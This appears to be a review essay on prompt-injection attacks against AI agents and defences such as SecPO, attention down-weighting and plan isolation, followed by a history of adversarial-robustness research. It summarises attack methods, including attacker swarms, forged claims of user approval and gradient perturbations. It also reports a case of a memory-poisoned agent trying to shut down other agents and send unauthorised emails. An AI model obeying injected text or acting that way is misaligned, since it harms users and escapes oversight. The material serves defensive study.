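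People also find attacks that programs miss. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which contestants attacked leading models through an interactive interface. Kurakin and colleagues report that the contestants consistently found ways past the defences. By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this figure comes from replaying old attacks on new models, so it is weak evidence of what the same people could do if they tried again.

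The number of attempts does not show how much an attack costs, because one attempt may take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the effort needed to break a system. They estimate the operations for one pass through a model as

C ≈ 2 · N · L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. They then add up all the passes an attack needs, including those through any model that helps the attacker. Against Tulu 3 after preference training, the rewriting attack succeeded most often within 10 queries, but templates were cheaper. To succeed on half of the requests, templates took about 41 trillion operations per request, rewriting 80 trillion and gradients 521 trillion.

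When Chen and colleagues trained a model to resist injections, the mean cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the mean number of queries from 109 to 227. The figures for the trained model come from only seven successful attacks. The higher cost is still small compared with what an attacker could steal from a bank account.

### Training a model to resist

One line of defence trains the model itself to ignore instructions in untrusted material. Before Chen and colleagues, the best-defended model of this kind was Meta-SecAlign. Its training examples contain simulated injections, each with a good response, which carries out the user's task, and a bad one, which obeys the injection. Let Δ be how strongly a model prefers the good response, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Training reduces the loss

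−log σ(m), where m = β · [ Δ(model, injected text) − Δ(original model, injected text) ]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from the original, which helps it stay useful. But the original model is vulnerable to injected text, so staying close to it also limits the security gain.

SecPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the second term with the original model's preference when it reads the same text without the injection:

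m = β · [ Δ(model, injected text) − Δ(original model, clean text) ]

Suppose the original model prefers the good response by 20 on clean text and the bad one by 20 on injected text, and that β is 0.1. Halfway through training, the new model is indifferent between the two on injected text. The old margin is then 2, and the new one is −2. The next update pushes the model towards the good response with strength σ(−m), where m is the margin. This is 0.12 under the old loss and 0.88 under the new one, so the old loss changes the model very little even though it still doesn't prefer the good response on injected text.

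Chen and colleagues also used stronger training attacks. For each example, a program tried up to 240 injections on the model in training and kept the best. They reused the resulting examples to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows how often adaptive attacks then succeeded at least once.

| Attack and test | Attempts | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, simple instructions | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
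| Tree search, simple instructions | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, simple instructions | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, AgentDojo | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the first three rows by their highest values, 13.3 per cent for SecPO and 94.0 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. These values come from different attacks, one with 800 attempts and the other with 10, so the fair comparison is between 13.3 and 93.7 per cent, a difference almost as large. Stronger training attacks alone reduced the 93.7 per cent to 60.9 per cent, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3 per cent. The resulting model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks.

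Most of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another benchmark, 140 of 1,838 fixed attacks succeeded, and in 75 of those cases the agent also finished the user's task. A user who checked only the result might not notice anything wrong.

Stronger training attacks do not always produce a stronger model. He and colleagues compared two programs that learn to write injections. The first fooled the untrained agent 69 per cent of the time and the second 33 per cent, but training on the first program's attacks gave a weaker defence. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time after that training, compared with 27.5 per cent after training on the second program's attacks. Both programs tended to rephrase a few tricks that worked. He and colleagues rewarded their own program for finding new kinds of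 trick, and adaptive attacks that can take hundreds of queries per task then succeeded 0 to 10 per cent of the time on AgentDojo.

Shilov and colleagues change how the network processes untrusted text. Software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the markers, and each attention head learns how much to reduce the weight of each kind. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injection, multiplying the injection's weight by 0.1 cuts its share from a half to one eleventh. Other heads can still give the untrusted text full weight, so the model can summarise it. The method adds only 46,080 parameters to Llama 3.3.

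They tested the method against attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which practised on some goals before pursuing new ones. The best attacker succeeded 97 per cent of the time against an undefended model, GPT-OSS-20B, 85 per cent when the model had training similar to Meta-SecAlign's, and 10 per cent when it had the new method. Because the attackers practised first, these rates cannot be compared with those after 800 attempts at one task. An attacker who knew the weights of the model with the new defence could still fool it half the time, but needed about three times as much computation.

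### Stronger attackers and larger models

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tested a more powerful attack, in which sixteen agents in eight teams search for an injection, share notes and look at one another's best attempts. Each agent can make 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of up to 320. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, another copy of Argon was still resisting in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66 after 320. Three smaller Gemini models resisted in 1, 6 and 10 scenarios. The researchers had switched off the defences Google runs outside its models, so its products may do better.

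Kurakin and colleagues did not test SecPO, so its 8.8 per cent on AgentDojo and Argon's 34 per cent cannot be used to rank the two. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo test was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The swarm results suggest that a better attacker would do more damage. Against three weaker Gemini attackers, Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. However, SecPO might do better in the swarm's scenarios because it trains on injections with similarly harmless goals. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may defeat their model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on model training alone.

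Making models larger does not secure them either. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the success rate within 10 queries fell from 99 to 73 per cent for gradient attacks, but only from 99 to 94 per cent for template attacks. Breaking the largest model with gradients took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, mostly because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run, rather than because it resists attacks better.

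Newer models can be capable without being resistant to attack. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on ordinary benchmarks, but each resisted the swarm in only 1 of 100 scenarios. More capable models are also better at attacking, so progress in general capability helps attackers as well as defenders.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

The other line of defence is to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to limit the consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues take this approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2026). One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, checking each action against rules about where data may go.

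Suppose a user asks the agent to find a meeting date in an email and add it to the calendar. The plan has two steps. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, that instruction can't add a third step, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is or how often the attacker tries, so it is a stronger assurance than a low attack success rate in a test.

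The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads, so the email can still contain the wrong date. In one test described by Chen and colleagues, the injected text is an instruction to give a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. The agent can obey without using a forbidden tool or taking an extra step, because it was going to give an answer anyway.

The design also works poorly when the user cannot say in advance what should happen. The planning model can turn "If the shoes I bought have a rating below 4, order a better pair" into a plan with a condition, but it cannot plan for "Deal with whatever my accountant asks for" because the steps depend on an email it must not read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation makes an agent ignore legitimate requests along with malicious ones.

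Looser restrictions allow more tasks but give no such guarantee. Maloyan's defences restrict an agent to the tools listed for its current session, use cryptographic codes to detect tampering with tool calls, and run generated code in isolation. Across 847 simulated scenarios, they reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent. An attacker can presumably still misuse a listed tool.

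Filters that scan text for injections before the agent reads it miss attacks with unusual wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two filters on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling these emails from the rest. The test was hard because a claim of permission is suspicious only to someone who knows what the user has allowed.

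An agent's memory can also let an attack outlast a single task. *Caging the Agents* describes a case study by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with them. The agent's memory linked to the document, which outsiders could edit. Someone later added malicious instructions to it, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. Separating the user's request from today's emails would not prevent this if the planning model treated the memory as trusted input.

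### Whether agents will always be fooled

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Sometimes this is true, and sometimes the sender has made it up. An agent that cannot check sees the same email in both cases, so it has to pay with the same probability, q. Therefore

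share of false requests paid + share of genuine requests refused = q + (1 − q) = 1

The agent can reduce one share only by increasing the other. Better training does not change their sum, because the email lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

To show that attackers can exploit this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant that was allowed to read messages but not send them. The attacker, another language model, had up to 45 attempts per scenario, in three series of up to 15. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for emails not tailored to the assistant. The most common trick was to forge evidence that the user had already agreed.

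The argument depends on what the agent can check. If nine in ten genuine approvals appear in a register that outsiders cannot alter, an agent that pays only registered claims refuses a tenth of the genuine requests and pays none of the false ones. The sum of the two error rates falls from 1 to 0.1. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that cryptographic proof of identity, records and questions to the user can help in this way, and that their theorem does not show that two indistinguishable cases always exist. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work more independently. Many of the forgeries in their experiment look easy to check, since an assistant with access to the user's sent mail could search for the message the user supposedly wrote.

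Chen and colleagues define the problem more narrowly. In their tests, software marks untrusted text for the model, and the model should never follow instructions in that text. The impossibility argument is much weaker there because the agent does not have to decide whether a claim of permission is true. Shilov and colleagues make the same assumption and describe their method as a complement to work on context. The assumption suits an agent that summarises web pages but not one that handles refunds, because a refund may properly depend on the contents of an outsider's email.

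Human assistants also receive forged approvals and sometimes believe them. Organisations manage this by checking more carefully when more could be lost, and the same approach can work for agents. An agent could confirm a meeting based on an unverified email, since the user can cancel it, but ask the user before sending money. But if it asks too often, people may approve requests without reading them, which Syed and colleagues list as approval fatigue.

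## How research on robustness spread between kinds of learning

Researchers who study attacks on language-model agents can draw on earlier work on classifiers, web data and game-playing programs. Robustness was already a subject of research in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning before deep networks were common. The later spread of deep networks can explain how attacks that use gradients spread from supervised learning to the other two. In 2013 and 2014, researchers found that deep networks misclassified subtly altered pictures. Deep networks then took over the other kinds of learning because they kept improving with more data and computing power, and the attacks spread with them.

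### Older fields with a similar problem

Robust statistics, robust control, robust decision processes and adversarial spam filtering all deal with versions of one problem:

min over θ of max over u in U of L(θ, u)

Here θ is what the designer chooses, u is what the designer cannot control, U is the range of values u might take, and L is the loss. In robust statistics, u is the corrupted part of the data. In a robust Markov decision process, it is the true transition probabilities, and in spam filtering it is the spammer's wording.

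In robust control, u is the difference between a machine and the model that engineers used to design its controller. Suppose a controller corrects a vehicle's speed once a second. If e is the error in the speed, m the vehicle's mass and k the strength of the correction, a simple model gives

next error = (1 − k/m) · e

The error shrinks as long as k/m is between 0 and 2. An engineer who assumes a mass of 1,250 kg might set k to 2,200, which makes each error 0.76 times as large as the last, with the opposite sign. But if the vehicle weighs only 1,000 kg, each error is 1.2 times as large as the last, and the speed swings further and further from its target. A robust design for masses from 1,000 to 1,500 kg keeps k below 2,000. The reasoning is the same as in adversarial training, although no learning or adversary is involved.

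These fields seem to have had little influence on early work on deep networks. Gilmer and colleagues, citing a review by Biggio and Roli, reported in 2018 that research on defences against small perturbations had mostly developed without close connections to earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion. This is evidence of a gap between security researchers and deep-learning researchers, but it does not show how much either group knew about robust control. The fields did have some links. *ANTIDOTE* applied robust statistics to poisoned network traffic in 2009, and the formula that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training in 2017 is a case of the formula above.

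### The order of events

The table lists early influential works. Earlier ones may exist, so the dates show roughly when a topic became visible.

| Year | System under attack | Work | Deep network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Spam filters (supervised) | Lowd and Meek's good-word attack | No |
| 2009 | Detectors of unusual network traffic (unsupervised) | *ANTIDOTE* | No |
| 2013 | Clustering (unsupervised) | Biggio and colleagues | No |
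| 2013–14 | Image classifiers (supervised) | Szegedy and colleagues, then Goodfellow and colleagues | Yes |
| 2017 | Reinforcement learning policies | *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* | Yes |
| 2018 | Generative language models | Song's account of extracting secrets from training data | Yes |
| 2021 | Self-supervised models of pictures and captions | Carlini and Terzis | Yes |

Attacks on unsupervised methods appeared before or around the same time as the famous results on deep classifiers, so those results cannot have inspired them. The attacks more likely came from security research. Biggio, who led the work on clustering, also led *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, the first paper on Carlini's (2018) reading list on adversarial examples.

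Reinforcement learning also had its own tradition of robustness research. Researchers had published robust versions of Markov decision processes by 2005, and work on learning what reward a person wants is older. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that the three most cited works on reward learning dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009. They add that much of this research aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users, so not all of it reflected concern about faulty rewards.

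From 2014 on, the order in which attacks appeared fits the deep-learning explanation better. Attacks on deep classifiers came first, and attacks on deep policies, language models and self-supervised models followed within about seven years. But the same order could arise if researchers attacked each new kind of model once it became popular.

### What researchers said at the time

Between 2016 and 2018, some researchers described where they thought the field was going. *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (Marquart, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, gives the clearest example. It describes a project led by Fuxin Li at Oregon State University. Li's team built a detector that caught 90 per cent of adversarial images while flagging fewer than 10 per cent of ordinary ones. The team planned to extend the approach to networks that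 process sequences and to deep reinforcement learning. Li's reason was that a robot needs to detect when its perception is unreliable, because if it mistakes a wall for an object, it may drive into the wall to fetch it.

This plan is direct evidence that someone extended a concern about classifiers to reinforcement learning because both used deep networks. It does not show that the extension worked, and detectors of this type often failed against adaptive attacks.

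About two months later, Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reported from a leading conference that adversarial examples could now sabotage neural network policies and also worked on networks that divide a picture into objects. In December 2018, the computer scientist Dawn Song told a workshop that most existing work still concerned image classification with a known model. According to the National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019), her team was studying adversarial examples "through generative models", deep reinforcement learning and systems that answer questions about pictures. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, since Song also described using generative models to create attacks. She did say specifically that adversarial examples could fool reinforcement learning agents that played Atari games or controlled simulated bodies.

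An earlier statement suggests that concern about robustness in reinforcement learning did not depend on attacks on image classifiers. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) welcomed a list of research problems from Google Brain and its academic and industrial partners as a milestone in keeping reinforcement learning agents and other AI systems robust. The list focused on accidents, and its examples included cleaning robots. The motive she described was that systems were becoming more autonomous and powerful.

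### What the publication counts can show

Toner and Acharya, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted papers in groups linked by citations. They searched for groups in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained keywords such as "adversarial example", "machine learning security" and "safe exploration", then checked titles and abstracts by hand. Three groups, of 4,406, 967 and 781 papers, dealt mainly with robustness. Almost none of these papers appeared before 2014. The groups grew slowly from about 2015 and steeply from about 2017. The reward-learning groups grew more steadily, which Toner and Acharya suggest may be because interest in robotics was steadier than interest in deep learning.

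Robustness research on spam and network intrusion was well under way by 2014, although the groups contain almost no papers from before then. Citations define the groups, so older papers drop out if newer ones seldom cite them, as we would expect given the lack of contact that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

Two other counts show growth at a similar time. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Both yearly counts stayed low until about 2015, and works on attacks outnumbered those on defences from 2016. The apparent decline after 2022 probably reflects the time reviews take to cite new work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found increasing growth since 2016. They assume deep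 learning is part of the cause but do not test this.

The counts differ on which kind of robustness gets the most attention. The largest of the three CSET groups, with 72 per cent of their papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 110 papers address noise and outliers and only 49 address adversarial attacks. Each search favoured the type of robustness it found to be most common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh combined terms for AI and machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so their search would find a paper on noisy labels more easily than one described only as an attack. Toner and Acharya included "adversarial example" among their keywords but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it in too many areas.

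The longest list of papers, Carlini's, covers only adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that the list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 and introduces a continuation by a research group there. The continuation had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, compared with an average of roughly 2,000 a year on Carlini's list from late 2019, which suggests that interest has not faded.

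But the new list relies on a classifier that learned from the old one, and it includes every paper scored at 40 per cent or more. One entry from August 2026 compares detectors of AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which has little to do with adversarial examples. The classifier probably misses relevant papers too. Several papers on traditional adversarial examples scored 99 per cent that month, while one on prompt injection in agents scored 59. Other papers on agents may have fallen below the threshold because of distribution shift, since they use vocabulary that is new to the classifier.

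Raw totals also rise because machine learning has grown. Three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share would have had about 4.5 times as many papers in 2025. These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it. The paper counts only 298 papers on adversarial robustness over eight years, far fewer than Carlini's list, partly because it has a separate category for reliability, which may have included many papers on ordinary classifiers.

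None of these studies counts papers separately for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh come closest, having mapped which terms occur together. They found one cluster for safe reinforcement learning, one for supervised learning and one for adversarial attacks, mostly on deep networks. They did not find a cluster for unsupervised learning or count the papers in each cluster. A proper test of the deep-learning explanation would label each robustness paper by the kind of learning its target system used, then calculate these papers as a share of all papers on that kind of learning. If the explanation is right, robustness should take up a growing share of reinforcement learning papers soon after deep networks become common there, and a smaller share where older methods survive.

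### Why gradient attacks carried over

The fast gradient sign method needs only a network and a number to increase. For a classifier, the number is the loss on the correct label. A reinforcement learning policy has no correct label for each observation, but an attacker can use the action a* that the policy currently prefers:

s′ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ [ −log π(a* | s) ])

An attacker can use the gradient to change a reinforcement learning agent's observation s so that its preferred action becomes less likely. To hide from an anomaly detector based on an autoencoder, the attacker moves the input against the gradient of the reconstruction error, so that the network reconstructs it better. For a model like CLIP, the attacker can reduce the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its caption. A language model's input consists of tokens, which cannot be changed by a small fraction, but the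 attacker can still use the gradient to choose which replacements to try.

Reinforcement learning also became vulnerable to small input changes when it adopted deep networks. A simple agent may store its policy in a table with one row per state, and the table doesn't record whether one state is a slightly altered version of another. When an agent learns from camera images, an attacker can choose from millions of slightly different inputs. Older research on robust decision processes was mostly about uncertain environments, so this problem was largely new to reinforcement learning.

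Methods from image classification spread to large systems more easily than methods from control and decision theory, partly because they scale better. One gradient step takes about as much computation as a training step on one example, whatever the network learned to do, while exact worst-case planning is practical only in simple environments.

The method of attack carries over, but a particular altered input may not. According to Krakovna's report on the 2017 conference, when one model classified a picture of a school bus as a crocodile, another model had at most a 4 per cent chance of doing the same. Researchers could make such targeted attacks transfer by designing them against several models at once, but this seemed to work well only if one of those models had a similar architecture to the model being attacked.

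Several attacks that do not use the victim's gradients have spread just as widely, which weakens the explanation. The adversaries that beat KataGo learned by playing against it. Attackers can poison web data by buying expired domains, and a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence. The victims were all deep networks, but these methods draw little on research on altered images.

### Reuse, attackers and incentives

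Pretrained models gave researchers another reason to look beyond classifiers. A backdoor in a widely used pretrained model may affect every system built on it, whereas a faulty clustering of one company's mail affects only that company. Carlini and Terzis published their attack on contrastive learning in 2021, the year OpenAI released CLIP, but clustering had existed for decades before the 2013 attack on it. One quick response is weak evidence that reuse drew researchers' attention. A better test would be whether pretrained models that many developers use get more attention than similar models that few use.

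Song offered a different explanation at the 2018 workshop, that attackers follow new technology and sometimes lead it. This fits spam filters, which had real adversaries from the start, and coding agents, which attackers had exploited by February 2026. It fits image classifiers less well, because research on them grew quickly even though Raff and colleagues later found only one confirmed crime with a known loss among eight documented cases. Attackers also had little to gain from making an Atari-playing program lose. Researchers may have been preparing for future attacks, such as ones on self-driving cars, but in that case actual attacks did not drive the research.

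Models for tabular data (rows and columns, such as bank records) are another difficult case for this explanation. Businesses use them widely, and fraudsters have obvious reasons to fool them. Yet *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers only 53 publications, spread over 46 journals and conferences, and finds that the number per year levelled off after 2021. It suggests that researchers may have moved to foundation models (large pretrained models with many uses). The small number of publications also fits the gradient explanation, because many tabular models are decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

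Academic incentives could produce the same spread without any new danger. Zhang argues that researchers can often publish an attack by applying a known technique to a new target, while a defence has to withstand many attacks without making the model much less useful. If so, every new kind of model gives researchers more attacks to publish. Researchers could also try attacks on reinforcement learning without building a new system, because the Atari games and simulated bodies that Song mentioned were already common tests. If incentives were the main cause, attack papers should appear soon after each popular model, whether or not anyone depends on it. The surge of papers on membership inference after the release of the GPT models, which Zhang takes from another review, fits this prediction. But people soon depended on those models too, so the surge does not rule out the other causes.

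Funding probably mattered most at the beginning. Li's project had a grant from a programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as part of an effort on AI safety, so it supports both the deep-learning explanation and the funding one. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tracked a list of safety organisations and funders. At the three conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to at least one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. These funders can hardly account for most of the later growth, although the list leaves out much ordinary public funding and the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations.

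### Whether attention to security kept pace

Robustness and security did not spread together. In spam filtering and network monitoring, security came first because people were already attacking the systems. Research on deep image classifiers often used security terms, but much of it assumed an attacker who could make only small changes to an image, an assumption Gilmer and colleagues considered unrealistic. Similarly, early attacks in reinforcement learning altered an agent's observations, and researchers focused less on what the agent could access or damage until people gave agents real tools.

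Security and robustness were closer together in research on language models. At the same workshop where she described fooling game-playing agents, Song explained that someone could breach confidentiality by querying a language model trained on emails to recover credit card and social security numbers. She also warned that attackers could take control of a learning system through ordinary software flaws. By 2026, the three conferences had accepted 286 papers classified mainly as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), almost as many as the 298 on adversarial robustness. Red-teaming can also look for accidental harm, so these totals do not show how much research was on security compared with robustness.

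Publication counts cannot show how robustness research spread between kinds of learning because the terms are used too loosely. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* treats robustness and security as separate keywords for papers from 2010 to 2021, but it describes "safety" and "security" as generic terms that cause problems in searches. Papers on robustness are also widely dispersed across AI research. Some organisations use "robust" even more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) lists infinite ethics among the topics that could help AI remain "robust and beneficial".

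Of the cited works that Zhang classified, 629 came from AI conferences and journals and 279 from security ones. The security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, compared with 1.1 at the AI venues. Most of this research therefore reached readers through the AI community, which usually studies models. Security specialists are more familiar with questions about passwords, permissions and the software around a model, and these questions became harder to ignore once language models began to send emails and run code. Wider deployment thus explains the attention to security better than it explains the earlier interest in altered pictures.
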